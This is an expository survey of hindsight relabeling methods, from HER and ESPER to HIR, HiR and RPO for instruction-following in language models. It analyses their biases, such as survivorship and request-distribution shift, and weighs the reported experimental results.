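Chance can mislead an imitator even if nobody was pursuing another goal. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows this with a gambling task in which the model is asked to earn a given score. The first action always earns 1. The second earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the third also loses on average. The data come from an agent that chooses at random. Of the episodes that earned exactly 1, two thirds used the first action and one third used the second. A model trained to imitate them therefore picks the second action a third of the time when asked for a score of 1, and averages −0.17.

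They prove that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, imitation reliably achieves an outcome $z$ exactly when

$$p(s_t \mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},\,z)$$

The left side is the probability of the next state given everything so far. The right side is the same probability among episodes that went on to achieve $z$. If the two are equal, knowing that an episode succeeded tells us nothing about how lucky it was. They are not equal in the safe-or-gamble example, since 30% of all gambles reach A but 100% of the gambles labeled A do.

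Their correction, ESPER, replaces the achieved score with an expected one. A network sorts episodes into groups that reveal which actions the agent took but don't help a second network predict how the environment will respond, so winning and losing runs of the same gamble end up in the same group. ESPER labels each episode with its group's average score, then trains the model to imitate the episode's actions when that average is the requested score.

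ESPER scored the full 1.0 in the gambling task, while ordinary imitation scored −0.02. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER won about 80% of games, compared with about 60% for ordinary imitation. Giving ordinary imitation 20 times as much data made no difference. But ESPER needs a good model of the environment, and training two networks against each other is sensitive to settings. Paster and colleagues tested it only with scores as goals and note that averages may work less well for other goals, such as images.

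*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) relabels returns repeatedly instead. One pass can connect an episode to a better continuation elsewhere in the data only once. After $H-1$ passes over episodes of $H$ steps, each action's label equals the expected return from taking it and then making the best choices that the data cover. These labels form a value function, which outcome-conditioned imitation was meant to avoid computing.

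Counting only very high scores as successes makes the problem worse. Russo simulates a choice among 100 options, 99 of which average 0.5 but often land near 0 or 1, while one reliably gives about 0.9. A policy trained to imitate episodes that score above a moderately high threshold quickly finds the reliable option. If the threshold is too high, most successes come from the volatile options, and the policy trained on them does worse than choosing at random.

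### Why Q-learning doesn't remove the luck

HER has a related problem, although it doesn't copy actions, because it chooses the substitute goal after chance has affected the outcome. *USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) calls this survivorship bias. One of the paper's test grids has a shortcut through an area that stops the robot 75% of the time. A robot that gets stuck never reaches the far side, so HER never relabels that episode with a goal there. The relabeled data for those goals therefore contain only successful crossings.

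They derive the size of the distortion. Leaving out the terms for the original goal and the time remaining, the probability of next state $s'$ among transitions relabeled with $g'$ is

$$p(s' \mid s,a,g') = \frac{p(g' \mid s')}{p(g' \mid s,a)}\; p(s' \mid s,a)$$

Suppose a robot that gets across has a probability $q$ of later reaching some point $g'$. Before the crossing, that probability is $0.25q$. The first probability is 4 times the second, so relabeling with $g'$ makes a crossing that works 25% of the time look certain to work. HER also keeps some transitions with their original goals, which reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. On this grid, HER learned to take the shortcut, while Q-learning without relabeling took the longer, safe route and succeeded more often.

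Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove that HER has no such bias in a deterministic environment where every goal is reachable from every starting point. They also construct a case where it fails badly, by adding an action that sends the agent to a random place and freezes it there. Relabeling turns every jump into a success, because it makes wherever the agent landed the goal. In their experiments, HER learned to jump every time.

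USHER corrects the bias by weighting each update. It computes the weights from an extra network output that estimates how likely each goal is to come up later. Weighting can't restore the runs where robots got stuck, which are missing from the relabeled data for far-side goals, so USHER also draws some goals at random.

USHER also gives the network both the goal the agent was pursuing and the goal used to compute the reward. For continuous goals, Schramm and colleagues prove that the estimates are correct in the limit when the two goals are the same, because relabeled transitions almost never match the original goal exactly. But the network shares its parameters across all pairs of goals, so bias from relabeled pairs can still affect its estimates for the original goal.

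In a simulated throwing task with unpredictable wind, USHER reached 75% success and HER 55%. On a physical robot whose shorter path was sometimes blocked, USHER reached six goals out of ten and HER four, but there were too few trials to show much. USHER matched HER on deterministic robot-arm tasks. Schramm and colleagues report that USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update. The proof assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, which wasn't true in the throwing task because of the wind.

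Blier and Ollivier remove the bias another way, by updating the value of whatever goal the agent has just reached and drawing the goals for the rest of the update independently of what happened. This makes the estimates noisier. Their method worked despite the freeze action but, unlike HER, couldn't learn to push a box with a robot arm.

### Requests that disappear from training

Relabeling also changes which requests the model practises. Let $p(x)$ be the share of users' requests that are $x$, let $\beta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives response $y$, and let $q(x' \mid x,y)$ be the probability that the relabeler then writes $x'$. The requests in the relabeled data have the distribution

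$$p_{\text{train}}(x') = \sum_{x} p(x) \sum_{y} \beta(y \mid x)\, q(x' \mid x,y)$$

If $\ell(x)$ is the model's average error on request $x$, the error that users experience is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,\ell(x) = \sum_x p_{\text{train}}(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\,\ell(x)$$

whenever $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ is above zero for every request that users make. Training on relabeled data minimizes the same sum without the fraction. This mismatch is request distribution shift. A request that makes up 10% of what users ask but 1% of the relabeled data gets a tenth of the weight it should have. If a request never appears in the relabeled data, its errors don't affect the training loss at all.

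The problem is worst for hard requests. In the earlier example, a model has an 80% chance of meeting each of ten constraints. If a relabeler deletes the constraints it misses, only 11% of the relabeled requests still contain all ten, though every user asked for ten. Another 27% contain nine, 30% contain eight, and the rest contain seven or fewer.

The shift would not harm a model with unlimited capacity and plenty of examples of every request, because it could learn each request separately. *Hindsight Planner* (2024), which trains planners for household robots, argues that relabeling moves the tasks away from those that matter in daily life and can make the resulting policy suboptimal, especially when there are few samples. The paper's own method has a language model reason about a flawed attempt and complete it correctly.

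An agent asked for a higher score than any in its training data can perform worse than if it had been asked for a modest one. In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent's actual score follows the requested score up to about the highest in the data, then drops sharply when the request goes higher.

Developers could reweight the relabeled data by $p(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$, but requests that are rare in that data would then get very large weights and make training unstable. Reweighting also can't restore requests that are missing from the data. Keeping the original requests in the data would restore them, but pure imitation can't learn from a request without a successful response.

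### When the response is the outcome

When a model produces text or an image in one turn, the response alone determines the outcome. Russo describes text generation as a deterministic process in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). Sampling is random, but the randomness is in the model's own choices, which training can change. A 29-word text has 29 words every time the model writes it. Chance therefore can't change a response's outcome unless that outcome depends on a user's reply or a tool's output.

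*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) relabels a language model's failed calculation by changing the target in the prompt to the number the calculation reached. If the model had to combine some numbers to make 24 but its steps make 22, the new target is 22. The same steps will always make 22, so this success can't be due to luck.

Pooling remains a problem when responses differ in quality. In the tides example, the 29-word answer never mentions the moon because the original request banned the word. The answer also fits the new request, which has no such ban, so a pass-or-fail check would accept it. But training on that pair teaches the model to avoid mentioning the moon when someone asks a plain question about tides.

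Graded scores don't solve the problem either. Eysenbach and colleagues convert graded rewards into labels by assigning each outcome a label with probability proportional to its reward. Suppose one text scores 0.6 as an answer to A, and another scores 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B. If the labels follow these probabilities, the numbers are the same as in the safe-or-gamble example. The average score on A falls from 0.60 to 0.50, even though the environment involves no luck.

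Relabeling also leaves a distribution shift between the training prompts and users' requests. If the arithmetic model never reaches a target, that target won't appear among its relabeled prompts, however often users ask for it. The model may still improve on that target, but only by generalizing from training on others.

If 10% of the responses labeled as successes for a request don't satisfy it, a model that perfectly imitates the labeled responses will fail that request 10% of the time. For example, suppose the arithmetic model writes "4 × 5 = 22". A relabeler that copies the stated result instead of recalculating it will change the target to 22, and training will reward the mistake.

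## How are failed answers turned into successes by rewriting the instruction?

A robot that misses its goal still ends up somewhere, but it's less obvious what instruction a wrong answer to an exam question satisfies. In *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) address this with Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR), which puts the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem" before each question. If the model gets the answer wrong, HIR changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem" and trains on the result as a success. As far as they know, they were the first to use hindsight relabeling on a language model.

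### Asking for a wrong answer

HIR alternates between two phases. In the first, the model answers questions from a training set, with enough randomness that its answers vary. In the second, a script compares the answers with the known solutions and swaps the instruction wherever an answer is wrong. The model then trains on all the answers, right and wrong, with a loss that has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{supervise}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}}$$

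The supervised part makes each answer more likely under its new instruction. The entropy part keeps the answers varied, so that the model goes on exploring. The contrastive part compares requests. If $x_k$ is the instruction and question in example $k$ of a batch, and $o_i$ is the answer in example $i$, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = -\sum_i \log \frac{P(o_i \mid x_i)}{\sum_k P(o_i \mid x_k)}$$

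This loss is lowest when each answer is likely under its own request and unlikely under the others. It is meant to stop the model from giving the same output whatever the instruction. But most of the other requests in a batch contain different questions, so the model can often tell the requests apart without using the instruction. The loss compares the "correct" and "wrong" instructions on the same question only when the batch contains that question with both.

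Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested HIR on 12 reasoning tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. They used FLAN-T5-large, a small model by today's standards, and compared HIR with three other training methods. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, gave the model a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Final-Answer RL trained the model to imitate its own correct answers and discarded the rest. Supervised fine-tuning trained it on the correct answer to every training question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the ball tasks, people swap balls several times and the model must work out who ends up with which ball.

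| Training | Average of 12 tasks | Five balls | Seven balls | Counting objects | Sorting words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 31.0 | 1.1 |
| PPO | 34.7 | 15.6 | 6.3 | 33.0 | 1.1 |
| Final-Answer RL | 56.2 | 15.6 | 10.0 | 56.7 | 3.4 |
| HIR | 67.7 | 61.2 | 42.6 | 65.0 | 3.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.1 | 17.0 | 13.4 | 70.0 | 24.7 |

Final-Answer RL ran on the same code as HIR with the same settings, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues report that it differed only in discarding the wrong answers. HIR's 11-point lead therefore suggests that training on the wrong answers helped the model answer correctly. More than half of that lead comes from the two ball tasks in the table. On the other ten tasks, HIR leads by 6 points.

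It is less clear what a model learns from the wrong answers. A wrong answer reveals the right one when a question has two options, but leaves six candidates when it has seven. A model that guesses at random among seven options will give a wrong answer, as requested, 86% of the time, so it can do well on the relabeled examples without tracking any balls.

With five balls, supervised fine-tuning reached 17% and HIR reached 61%. The failed answers gave HIR no facts that supervised fine-tuning lacked, because the right answer to a multiple-choice question already implies that all the others are wrong. HIR's lead probably comes from how the training ran. Removing label smoothing, a technique that keeps a model from becoming too sure of its training answers, cut HIR's score on a simple logic task from 91.7% to 23.3%, below the untrained model's 33.3%. The results also look noisy, since a smaller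 version of the model trained with HIR scored 36.8% with five balls and 68.3% with seven, although seven should be harder. Zhang, Liu and colleagues did not report a test without the contrastive loss, so its share of the gain is unknown.

A model learns more from wrong answers when the new instruction describes the error. For the counting task, Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tried instructions of the form "Give me a wrong answer that can be corrected by plus 1". If there are six fruits, the model has to answer 5, which it can't do reliably without counting them. Accuracy rose from 65% to 92%. However, the relabeler needs the right answer to write such an instruction, whereas the basic method only requires knowing whether the model's answer is right or wrong. Knowing only that was of little use for sorting words, where a list can be wrong in many ways.

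### Showing the model a bad answer

HIR trains the model to give wrong answers on request, though hardly any user would ask for one. *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2024) puts the bad answer into the request instead. A training text might contain a question, the word "Bad" with a poor answer, then the word "Good" with a better one. The model learns to write the better answer after seeing the poor one. Users later get good answers by adding only the word "Good" to the question.

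The two answers often resemble each other, so the model could learn to copy the first one with small changes. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues hide up to 5% of the earlier tokens at random during training. They describe HIR as a special case of their method in which the chain contains a single answer.

The closest test of the longer chain is a comparison with conditional fine-tuning, which trains on one labeled answer at a time. Hired labelers preferred Chain of Hindsight's summaries 42% of the time and conditional fine-tuning's 30% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. In dialogue, the figures were 37% and 22%. Training on both answers together seems to help, although the smallest models did slightly worse at summarization with Chain of Hindsight than with ordinary fine-tuning.

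### Deleting the constraints a response missed

Labels such as "wrong" and "bad" apply to a whole answer, but a response to a detailed instruction often fails only in part. Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR), a method from a different team, removes the constraints that the response missed, so the response satisfies the shortened instruction. Zhang, Yao and colleagues built a training set of 16,969 queries, each with at least five constraints and about seven on average. Code can check roughly three in five of these constraints, and a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, judges the others. For each query, the model being trained writes six responses, and HiR selects two that failed. The model then trains on all six responses under the full instruction and on a copy of each selected response under its shortened instruction.

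HiR picks the failed responses with the highest score

$$F(y) = H(y) + \lambda \times \frac{\text{constraints met}}{\text{all constraints}}, \qquad \lambda = 2 \times 1.05^{\,s}$$

where $s$ is the number of training steps so far. The entropy $H(y)$ measures how unsure the model was about each token as it wrote, added up over the whole response. Suppose one failed response has an entropy of 80 and meets two of five constraints, while another has an entropy of 60 and meets four. At the start of training, they score 80.8 and 61.6, so HiR prefers the first. By step 66, $\lambda$ has passed 50 and the second response scores higher. Early on, HiR replays responses that the model was unsure about, to encourage exploration. Later it replays those that came closest to success. Because the formula adds up the entropy instead of averaging it, long responses also have an advantage early in training.

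Each copy automatically gets a reward of 1, because the shortened instruction contains only constraints that the response met. If the response met none of the original constraints, HiR would keep only the bare task, such as "Explain tides", and still give the reward without checking whether the response explains tides. The risk of rewarding a response that fails the task is greatest early in training, when a rambling response can be selected for its entropy alone.

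### One response under two instructions

The model wrote each replayed response for the original instruction $q$, but it trains on the copy under the shortened instruction $q'$. Reinforcement learning algorithms of this type weight every token by a ratio: the token's probability under the current model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. For token $y_t$ of a replayed response, HiR uses

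$$\rho'_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid q', y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before the token. The numerator uses the rewritten request and the denominator uses the original one.

An ordinary ratio starts at 1 because the two models are identical before the first update, but this one can start at any positive value. If a token was likely only because of a deleted constraint, the ratio is small and training barely encourages that token. If a token is much more likely without the constraint, the ratio exceeds the algorithm's limit and the token has no effect on the update. Zhang, Yao and colleagues found that HiR excludes more tokens this way than training without replay does, many of them connecting words with little content.

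*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* uses the same ratio in robotics and explains its weakness. An exact correction would multiply the ratios of all the steps so far, because a different instruction would probably have led the robot into a different situation. But these products shrink very quickly. In the robot's data, the median product was about two in a trillion, so exact correction would have left almost nothing to learn from. The median ratio for a single step was 0.94. Using single-step ratios biases the correction, but only slightly when the two instructions call for similar behaviour.

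Zhang, Yao and colleagues present HiR as learning two kinds of preference at once. One is the usual preference for good responses over bad ones. The other concerns a single replayed response $y^r$ under two instructions, and training increases the quantity

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_\theta(y^r \mid q')\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_\theta(y^r \mid q)\big]$$

with positive weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The response becomes more likely under the shortened instruction and less likely under the original one. Their derivation isn't exact, because it keeps a factor of $\pi_\theta$ that should cancel, but the two directions follow from the rewards of 1 and 0.

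The two pushes need not be equally strong. Suppose all six original responses fail with reward 0 and the two copies succeed with reward 1, so the average over the eight samples is 0.25. If training measures each reward against that average, each copy is 0.75 above it and each original is 0.25 below. The objective averages the copies over two samples and the originals over six, so a replayed response gets an upward push of $0.75/2 = 0.375$ and a downward push of $0.25/6 \approx 0.042$, which is about one-ninth as strong.

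Without the copies, all the rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from these samples. With the copies, the model learns that the deleted constraint matters if it distinguishes the two instructions well. If it treats the instructions as nearly the same, the push toward the failed response could outweigh the push against it, making that response more likely under the original instruction too.

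As evidence that the model learns the difference, Zhang, Yao and colleagues show two prompts where training with HiR shifted the model's attention toward constraint words such as "capital letters". Two examples don't prove much. A stronger test is whether the model gets better at following instructions with all their constraints in place.

### Replay or selection?

Performance improves. Zhang, Yao and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on seven benchmarks, counting a response as correct only if it met every constraint. The table shows the results for the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on IFEval (541 prompts) and MulDimIF (1,200 prompts), two benchmarks that code can grade.

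| Training | IFEval | MulDimIF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 35.8 |
| Reward only for meeting every constraint | 77.6 | 76.3 |
| Reward for the share of constraints met | 79.1 | 77.6 |
| Replay of randomly chosen responses | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Full HiR | 83.6 | 84.9 |

The runs in the second and third rows generate eight new responses per query, while HiR generates six and reuses two. HiR does better even though it generates a quarter fewer responses.

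Random replay uses the same all-or-nothing reward as the second row, so the difference between those rows is the best available estimate of what replay contributes. Replay adds 2.3 points on IFEval and 7.0 on MulDimIF. Choosing the responses by score instead of at random adds another 3.7 points on IFEval and 1.6 on MulDimIF. Selection therefore contributes more than replay on IFEval, where random replay barely improves on partial credit, but less on MulDimIF.

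The training data came partly from MulDimIF, which may be why every method gains so much on it. IFBench is a better test of whether the gains carry over, because its constraint types were chosen to be unfamiliar. On IFBench, the Llama model scored 25.3 with the all-or-nothing reward, 28.2 with random replay and 30.4 with full HiR.

Replaying randomly chosen failures beat the all-or-nothing reward for all three models on all seven benchmarks, with average gains of 2.5 points for the Llama model, 3.4 for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.2 for Qwen3-4B. Selecting which failures to replay added a further 1.8, 1.0 and 1.0 points on average, but made one result slightly worse. Random replay therefore accounts for about two thirds of HiR's advantage over the all-or-nothing reward.

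*Turning Failures into Value* (Guo, Xiong and colleagues) found random replay ineffective in reasoning tasks because failures differ so much from one another. It replayed them as failures, whereas HiR gives each one an instruction that it satisfies. Even a randomly chosen failure then becomes an example of meeting some constraints, which may explain why random replay works in HiR.

The smaller differences deserve caution. Zhang, Yao and colleagues averaged five evaluations of each model, but this doesn't show how much the scores would change if they trained the model again. *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen3-4B model with the same data and all-or-nothing reward but a different reinforcement learning algorithm. That model scored 74.3 on MulDimIF, while the baseline in the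 HiR experiments scored 78.3. This 4-point difference is larger than the 2.3 points by which HiR beat its baseline.

Training on constraints could also have damaged other abilities, so Zhang, Yao and colleagues tested the models on mathematics (MATH-500), science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) before and after HiR.

| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.8 → 49.0 | 30.8 → 29.5 | 34.9 → 37.7 |
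| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6 → 76.6 | 36.4 → 35.9 | 56.3 → 56.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.8 → 88.2 | 61.8 → 62.1 | 69.6 → 67.2 |

They conclude that there was no significant drop, and most of the changes are small enough to be chance. But the 2.4-point drop for Qwen3-4B is probably real, and so is the Llama model's 2.8-point gain, because MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions and the choice of questions alone would rarely move a score by more than about a point.

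### Broken JSON as a perfect answer

One prompt in the HiR paper requires the pros and cons of working abroad, "wrapped only in JSON format", with the keywords "compensated" and "immigrants". JSON is a strict format for data that programs can read. Suppose the model writes the pros and cons in JSON with both keywords but leaves out the closing brace. A program can't read the result, so the response fails the JSON constraint.

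HiR then deletes that constraint. The remaining request is for the pros and cons of working abroad with two keywords, and the broken JSON gets full reward for it. A person who sent that request would expect ordinary sentences. The response still shows traces of the deleted constraint, but the judge can't penalize them because it is prompted to assess one constraint at a time and disregard the rest. If HiR reversed the constraint instead, the request would at least still mention format.

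Such cases become more common late in training because HiR's selection rule then favors responses that missed only one constraint. Deleting a constraint can also leave behind others that depend on it. If the prompt had also asked for lowercase keys, the shortened instruction would still mention keys but no longer JSON.

The retained originals help with only part of this. The broken response also stays in the data under the full instruction with a reward of 0, which makes the model less likely to produce it when someone asks for JSON. Keeping the full instructions also limits how far the distribution of requests shifts. But the originals don't show what a good response looks like when nobody asks for JSON, which is when the traces do harm.

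The importance ratio gives some protection there. Suppose the model starts with an opening brace 90% of the time when asked for JSON and 2% of the time otherwise. The ratio for that token is $0.02/0.9$, or about 0.02, so training hardly encourages the model to open with a brace unasked. After the brace, JSON is the natural continuation under either instruction, so the later tokens have ratios near 1 and get almost full weight. This does little damage as long as the model rarely writes the brace unasked. The ratio is less effective against traces with no clear starting point, like clipped phrases in place of full sentences. Each word may be only slightly less likely without the constraint, so nearly all of them get close to full weight.

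None of the reported experiments isolates these traces. Random replay changes which failures HiR replays but keeps the deletion, the ratio and the original samples. Zhang, Yao and colleagues report no run without the original samples, so how much those samples contribute is also unknown. The benchmarks score whether a response meets the constraints in its prompt, so unrequested JSON would usually not lower the score.

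A direct test would give the trained model requests with no format constraint and count how often it uses one anyway. It is also possible to look for traces in the replayed responses themselves, with a measure that Zheng and colleagues developed for another purpose. They take a fixed response and compute, for each token and each constraint $c_i$,

$$\delta_i(t) = \log P(y_t \mid q, C, y_{<t}) - \log P(y_t \mid q, C \setminus c_i, y_{<t})$$

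where $q$ now stands for the task alone, $C$ is the full set of constraints and $C \setminus c_i$ is the set without $c_i$. A positive value means that the constraint made the token more likely. The opening brace in the example would score $\log 45$, or about 3.8. When a single constraint is missing and the same model does the scoring, this is the logarithm of HiR's ratio at the start of an update, with the sign reversed. HiR therefore already computes the numbers needed to find such tokens, and developers could use them to skip responses with strong traces.

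Zheng and colleagues use the measure in distillation, where a student model writes a response and a frozen teacher model scores each token. They add the values for all the constraints to the student's reward, which encourages tokens that the constraints call for. Only the teacher receives shortened requests, and the student always trains on the full one. This raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter student across seven benchmarks from 47.6 with ordinary distillation to 51.4.

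They also tried adding shortened requests to the student's training data. The student writes a new response to each shortened request, so the deleted constraints can't influence it. The average rose only to between 47.8 and 48.2, depending on how they shortened the requests. A larger 4-billion-parameter student went from 61.9 to at most 62.3. Distillation differs from HiR in too many ways for this result to be conclusive, but it suggests that practice on easier requests does little by itself. HiR's gains may depend more on the contrast between the two instructions, or on having some successes to learn from when every original response fails.

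## What happens when a missed constraint is reversed?

Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR) deletes the constraints that a response missed, while Reverse Preference Optimization (RPO) reverses them. Huang and colleagues designed RPO to remove the noise that comes from selecting the chosen response by how many constraints it satisfies.

Suppose a request has six constraints, A to F. One response meets A, B, C and D, and another meets D, E and F. The first response meets more constraints, so it becomes the chosen one, and training on the pair also teaches the model that E and F are unwanted.

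### Each response wins once

RPO reverses E and F, the two constraints that the first response missed. The first response now meets all six constraints and becomes the chosen response. RPO then goes back to the original request and reverses A, B and C, so that the second response meets all six.

| Request | First response meets | Second response meets |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E, F | 4 | 3 |
| A, B, C, D, not E, not F | 6 | 1 |
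| not A, not B, not C, D, E, F | 1 | 6 |

For each rewritten request $x'$, with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss is the DPO loss with a margin:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s_\theta(x',y_w) - s_\theta(x',y_l)\big] - m(d)\Big)$$

As before, $s_\theta$ is the log-probability a response has gained since training began. The margin $m(d)$ depends on $d$, the number of constraints on which the two responses differ. Here, $d = 5$. Both responses answer the same rewritten request, so the partition function cancels as it does in DPO.

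Suppose the margin were 0.1 per differing constraint. At the start of training, a pair that differs on one constraint would have a loss of 0.74, and a pair that differs on five would have a loss of 0.97. The model would have to separate the second pair further before its loss became small.

Reversal also widens the chosen response's lead, from one constraint to five in this example. Huang and colleagues argue that a wider gap gives training a clearer direction and makes it more robust to noise. If a judge wrongly credits the rejected response with one constraint, the error erases a lead of one but only reduces a lead of five to four.

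In the table, each of the five constraints on which the responses differ appears once as the user wrote it and once reversed, and the response that complies wins each time. The model learns nothing from D, because both responses meet it. If both responses missed a seventh constraint, RPO would reverse it in both requests, so the model would never see it in its original form. Another pair sampled for the same request could include the original form, but only if at least one response met the constraint. Neither pair in the table includes the original request with all six constraints as written.

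### Gains on two benchmarks

SysBench tests whether a model follows a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) over several rounds of conversation. With Llama-3.1-8B, RPO averaged 67.12 on SysBench and DPO averaged 62.53. On Multi-IF, where the user adds constraints over three turns, RPO scored 69.18 and DPO scored 66.66. Huang and colleagues also trained a 70-billion-parameter model, which outperformed GPT-4o, a leading model when it came out in 2024.

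The main RPO run used 20,000 pairs and the main DPO run used 5,000, so these scores alone don't separate the effect of reversal from the effect of more data. Some of the difference in the amount of data comes from the method itself, because RPO can use a response pair twice and doesn't need a response that meets every constraint.

Multi-IF covers eight languages, but the RPO score is an average over English and Chinese only. *IF-CRITIC* (2025), which trains a model to check responses against their constraints, uses the same protocol. It reports larger gains from GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains on fresh responses from the model, than from DPO, so beating DPO does not show that a method beats the best available training.

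Both benchmarks measure how well a model follows the constraints it receives, which is the right test for the original request. They can't show whether the model learned to do this from the constraints as written or from the reversed ones. They also don't measure whether the model has become more willing to obey a reversed constraint that it should question.

### How often a reversal goes wrong

The language model that reversed the constraints got most of them right in Huang and colleagues' audit of 500 reversals:

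| Verdict | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 85.2% | 426 |
| Acceptable | 4.0% | 20 |
| Bad | 8.4% | 42 |
| Constraint has no opposite | 2.4% | 12 |

About 89% of the reversed constraints were therefore usable. If errors were independent, all the reversed constraints would be usable in about 71% of requests with three of them and 56% of requests with five. Errors probably cluster in requests with vague demands, which would leave more of the other requests without errors.

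Some reversals go too far, such as one that required the response to end with a statement instead of a question. In another, "encourage the user" became "criticize the user", which would teach the model that a neutral remark is a good answer to a request for criticism.

Other reversed constraints still overlap with the original. Even the prompt that tells the language model how to reverse constraints gives "at most three" as the opposite of "at least three", though a list of exactly three items satisfies both. The true opposite is "at most two". Suppose the chosen response lists two items and the rejected one lists three. Both satisfy "at most three", but the three-item list is still labeled a failure.

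Such errors rarely make the wrong response win. In the six-constraint example, if E is reversed incorrectly, the first response still meets five of the six constraints and the second meets at most two. In the pair that RPO replaces, two constraints, E and F, favored the wrong response. With an error rate of about 11%, reversing both would produce 0.2 faulty constraints on average, and some of those would only fail to separate the responses, so the new pairs are much cleaner but still contain some noise.

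Constraints with no opposite are a smaller problem, since they made up 2.4% of the audit. Developers could delete them or leave out the affected pairs. Bad reversals, at 8.4%, are harder to deal with because someone has to notice them first.

### Is an opposite just as informative?

When a model misses a constraint, it has often done what it would have done anyway, and the reversed constraint asks for exactly that. This is a good reason to doubt RPO's premise that learning to follow a constraint is no different from learning to follow its opposite. For example, if a user bans the word "moon" from an explanation of tides and the model uses it, the reversed request requires the word. Most explanations of tides already contain "moon", so the model gets practice at using the word when it needed practice at avoiding it.

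Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how much harder a ban becomes when it goes against the model's habits. The study used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 2,500 prompts with a natural one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is". Rana first measured the probability $P_0$ that the model would give the natural answer, then told it not to use that word. Over 40,000 sampled answers, the probability of breaking the ban followed

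$$p = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0)$$

The model used the banned word in 5% of answers when $P_0$ was below 0.2 and in 44% when $P_0$ was 0.8 or more. In 27% of the prompts where the model's most likely answer broke the ban, the ban had made the word more likely. Asking for "Paris" in answer to the question about France would hardly have tested the model, so a ban on a word and a demand for the same word can differ greatly in difficulty.

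Larger and newer models also break bans. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) includes a constraint that forbids a letter. Fifteen models broke it 5,267 times in total. Claude 4.7 Opus accounted for 146 of these failures and GPT-5.5 for 58. Most of GPT-5.5's failures were refusals in which it used the forbidden letter while explaining that the task was infeasible.

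The same imbalance affects formatting. *Inverse IFEval* (Qinyan Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) turns common habits of well-trained models into requests for the opposite, such as ten pieces of advice with no list and no paragraph breaks. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct ranked fifth on IFEval, a test of ordinary constraints, but fifteenth on the inverted ones. It scored only 22% on the English formatting requests. Its rank should not have fallen so far if learning one side of a constraint taught the other.

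Li and colleagues tested this transfer more directly by applying training methods to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They measured how often the model met every constraint in an instruction, first with the original instructions and then with versions in which one constraint was replaced by its opposite, so that no response could satisfy both the old constraint and the new one.

| Training | Original | Opposite |
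|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 51.2 |
| From Complex to Simple | 74.1 | 53.7 |
| AutoIF | 74.1 | 51.2 |
| Rejection sampling | 75.7 | 62.5 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 90.7 | 68.8 |

AutoIF improved the model by only 3 points on the original instructions and not at all on the opposites. Scores on the opposites move in steps of 1.25 points, which suggests about 80 instructions, so a gain of 2.5 points means two more successes. Rejection sampling, which pairs passing responses with failing ones, gained more on the opposites than on the originals, so transfer evidently depends on the training data.

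RPO depends on transfer in the other direction, from opposites to originals, and the evidence for that is more favorable. When Li and colleagues removed the opposites from their training data, accuracy on the original instructions fell from 90.7% to 82.9%. But removing requests that only partly overlapped with the originals lowered it almost as much, to 84.3%. The test had 108 instructions, so the two results differ by only one or two instructions. Training on related requests helps, but opposites may have no special advantage. A stronger model also wrote many of the responses, so the result doesn't show how much a model learns from its own failed responses when they are paired with reversed requests.

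RPO may depend on the premise less than it seems to. Suppose one answer about tides uses the banned word "moon" and the other avoids it. In the pair that keeps the user's ban, the second answer is preferred, so the model trains directly on the difficult constraint. In the other pair, reversing the ban mainly prevents the preference for the first answer from teaching the model to ignore the ban. The doubt remains for constraints that no sampled response meets, because the model then trains only on their easy opposites.

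### Requests that nobody makes

Few users ask an assistant to criticize them, so training on such requests shifts the distribution of training requests away from what users usually ask. Some of this training may still be useful. *Inverse IFEval* treats unusual instructions as a measure of how well a model generalizes, like the puzzles in an intelligence test, and does not claim that they are useful in themselves.

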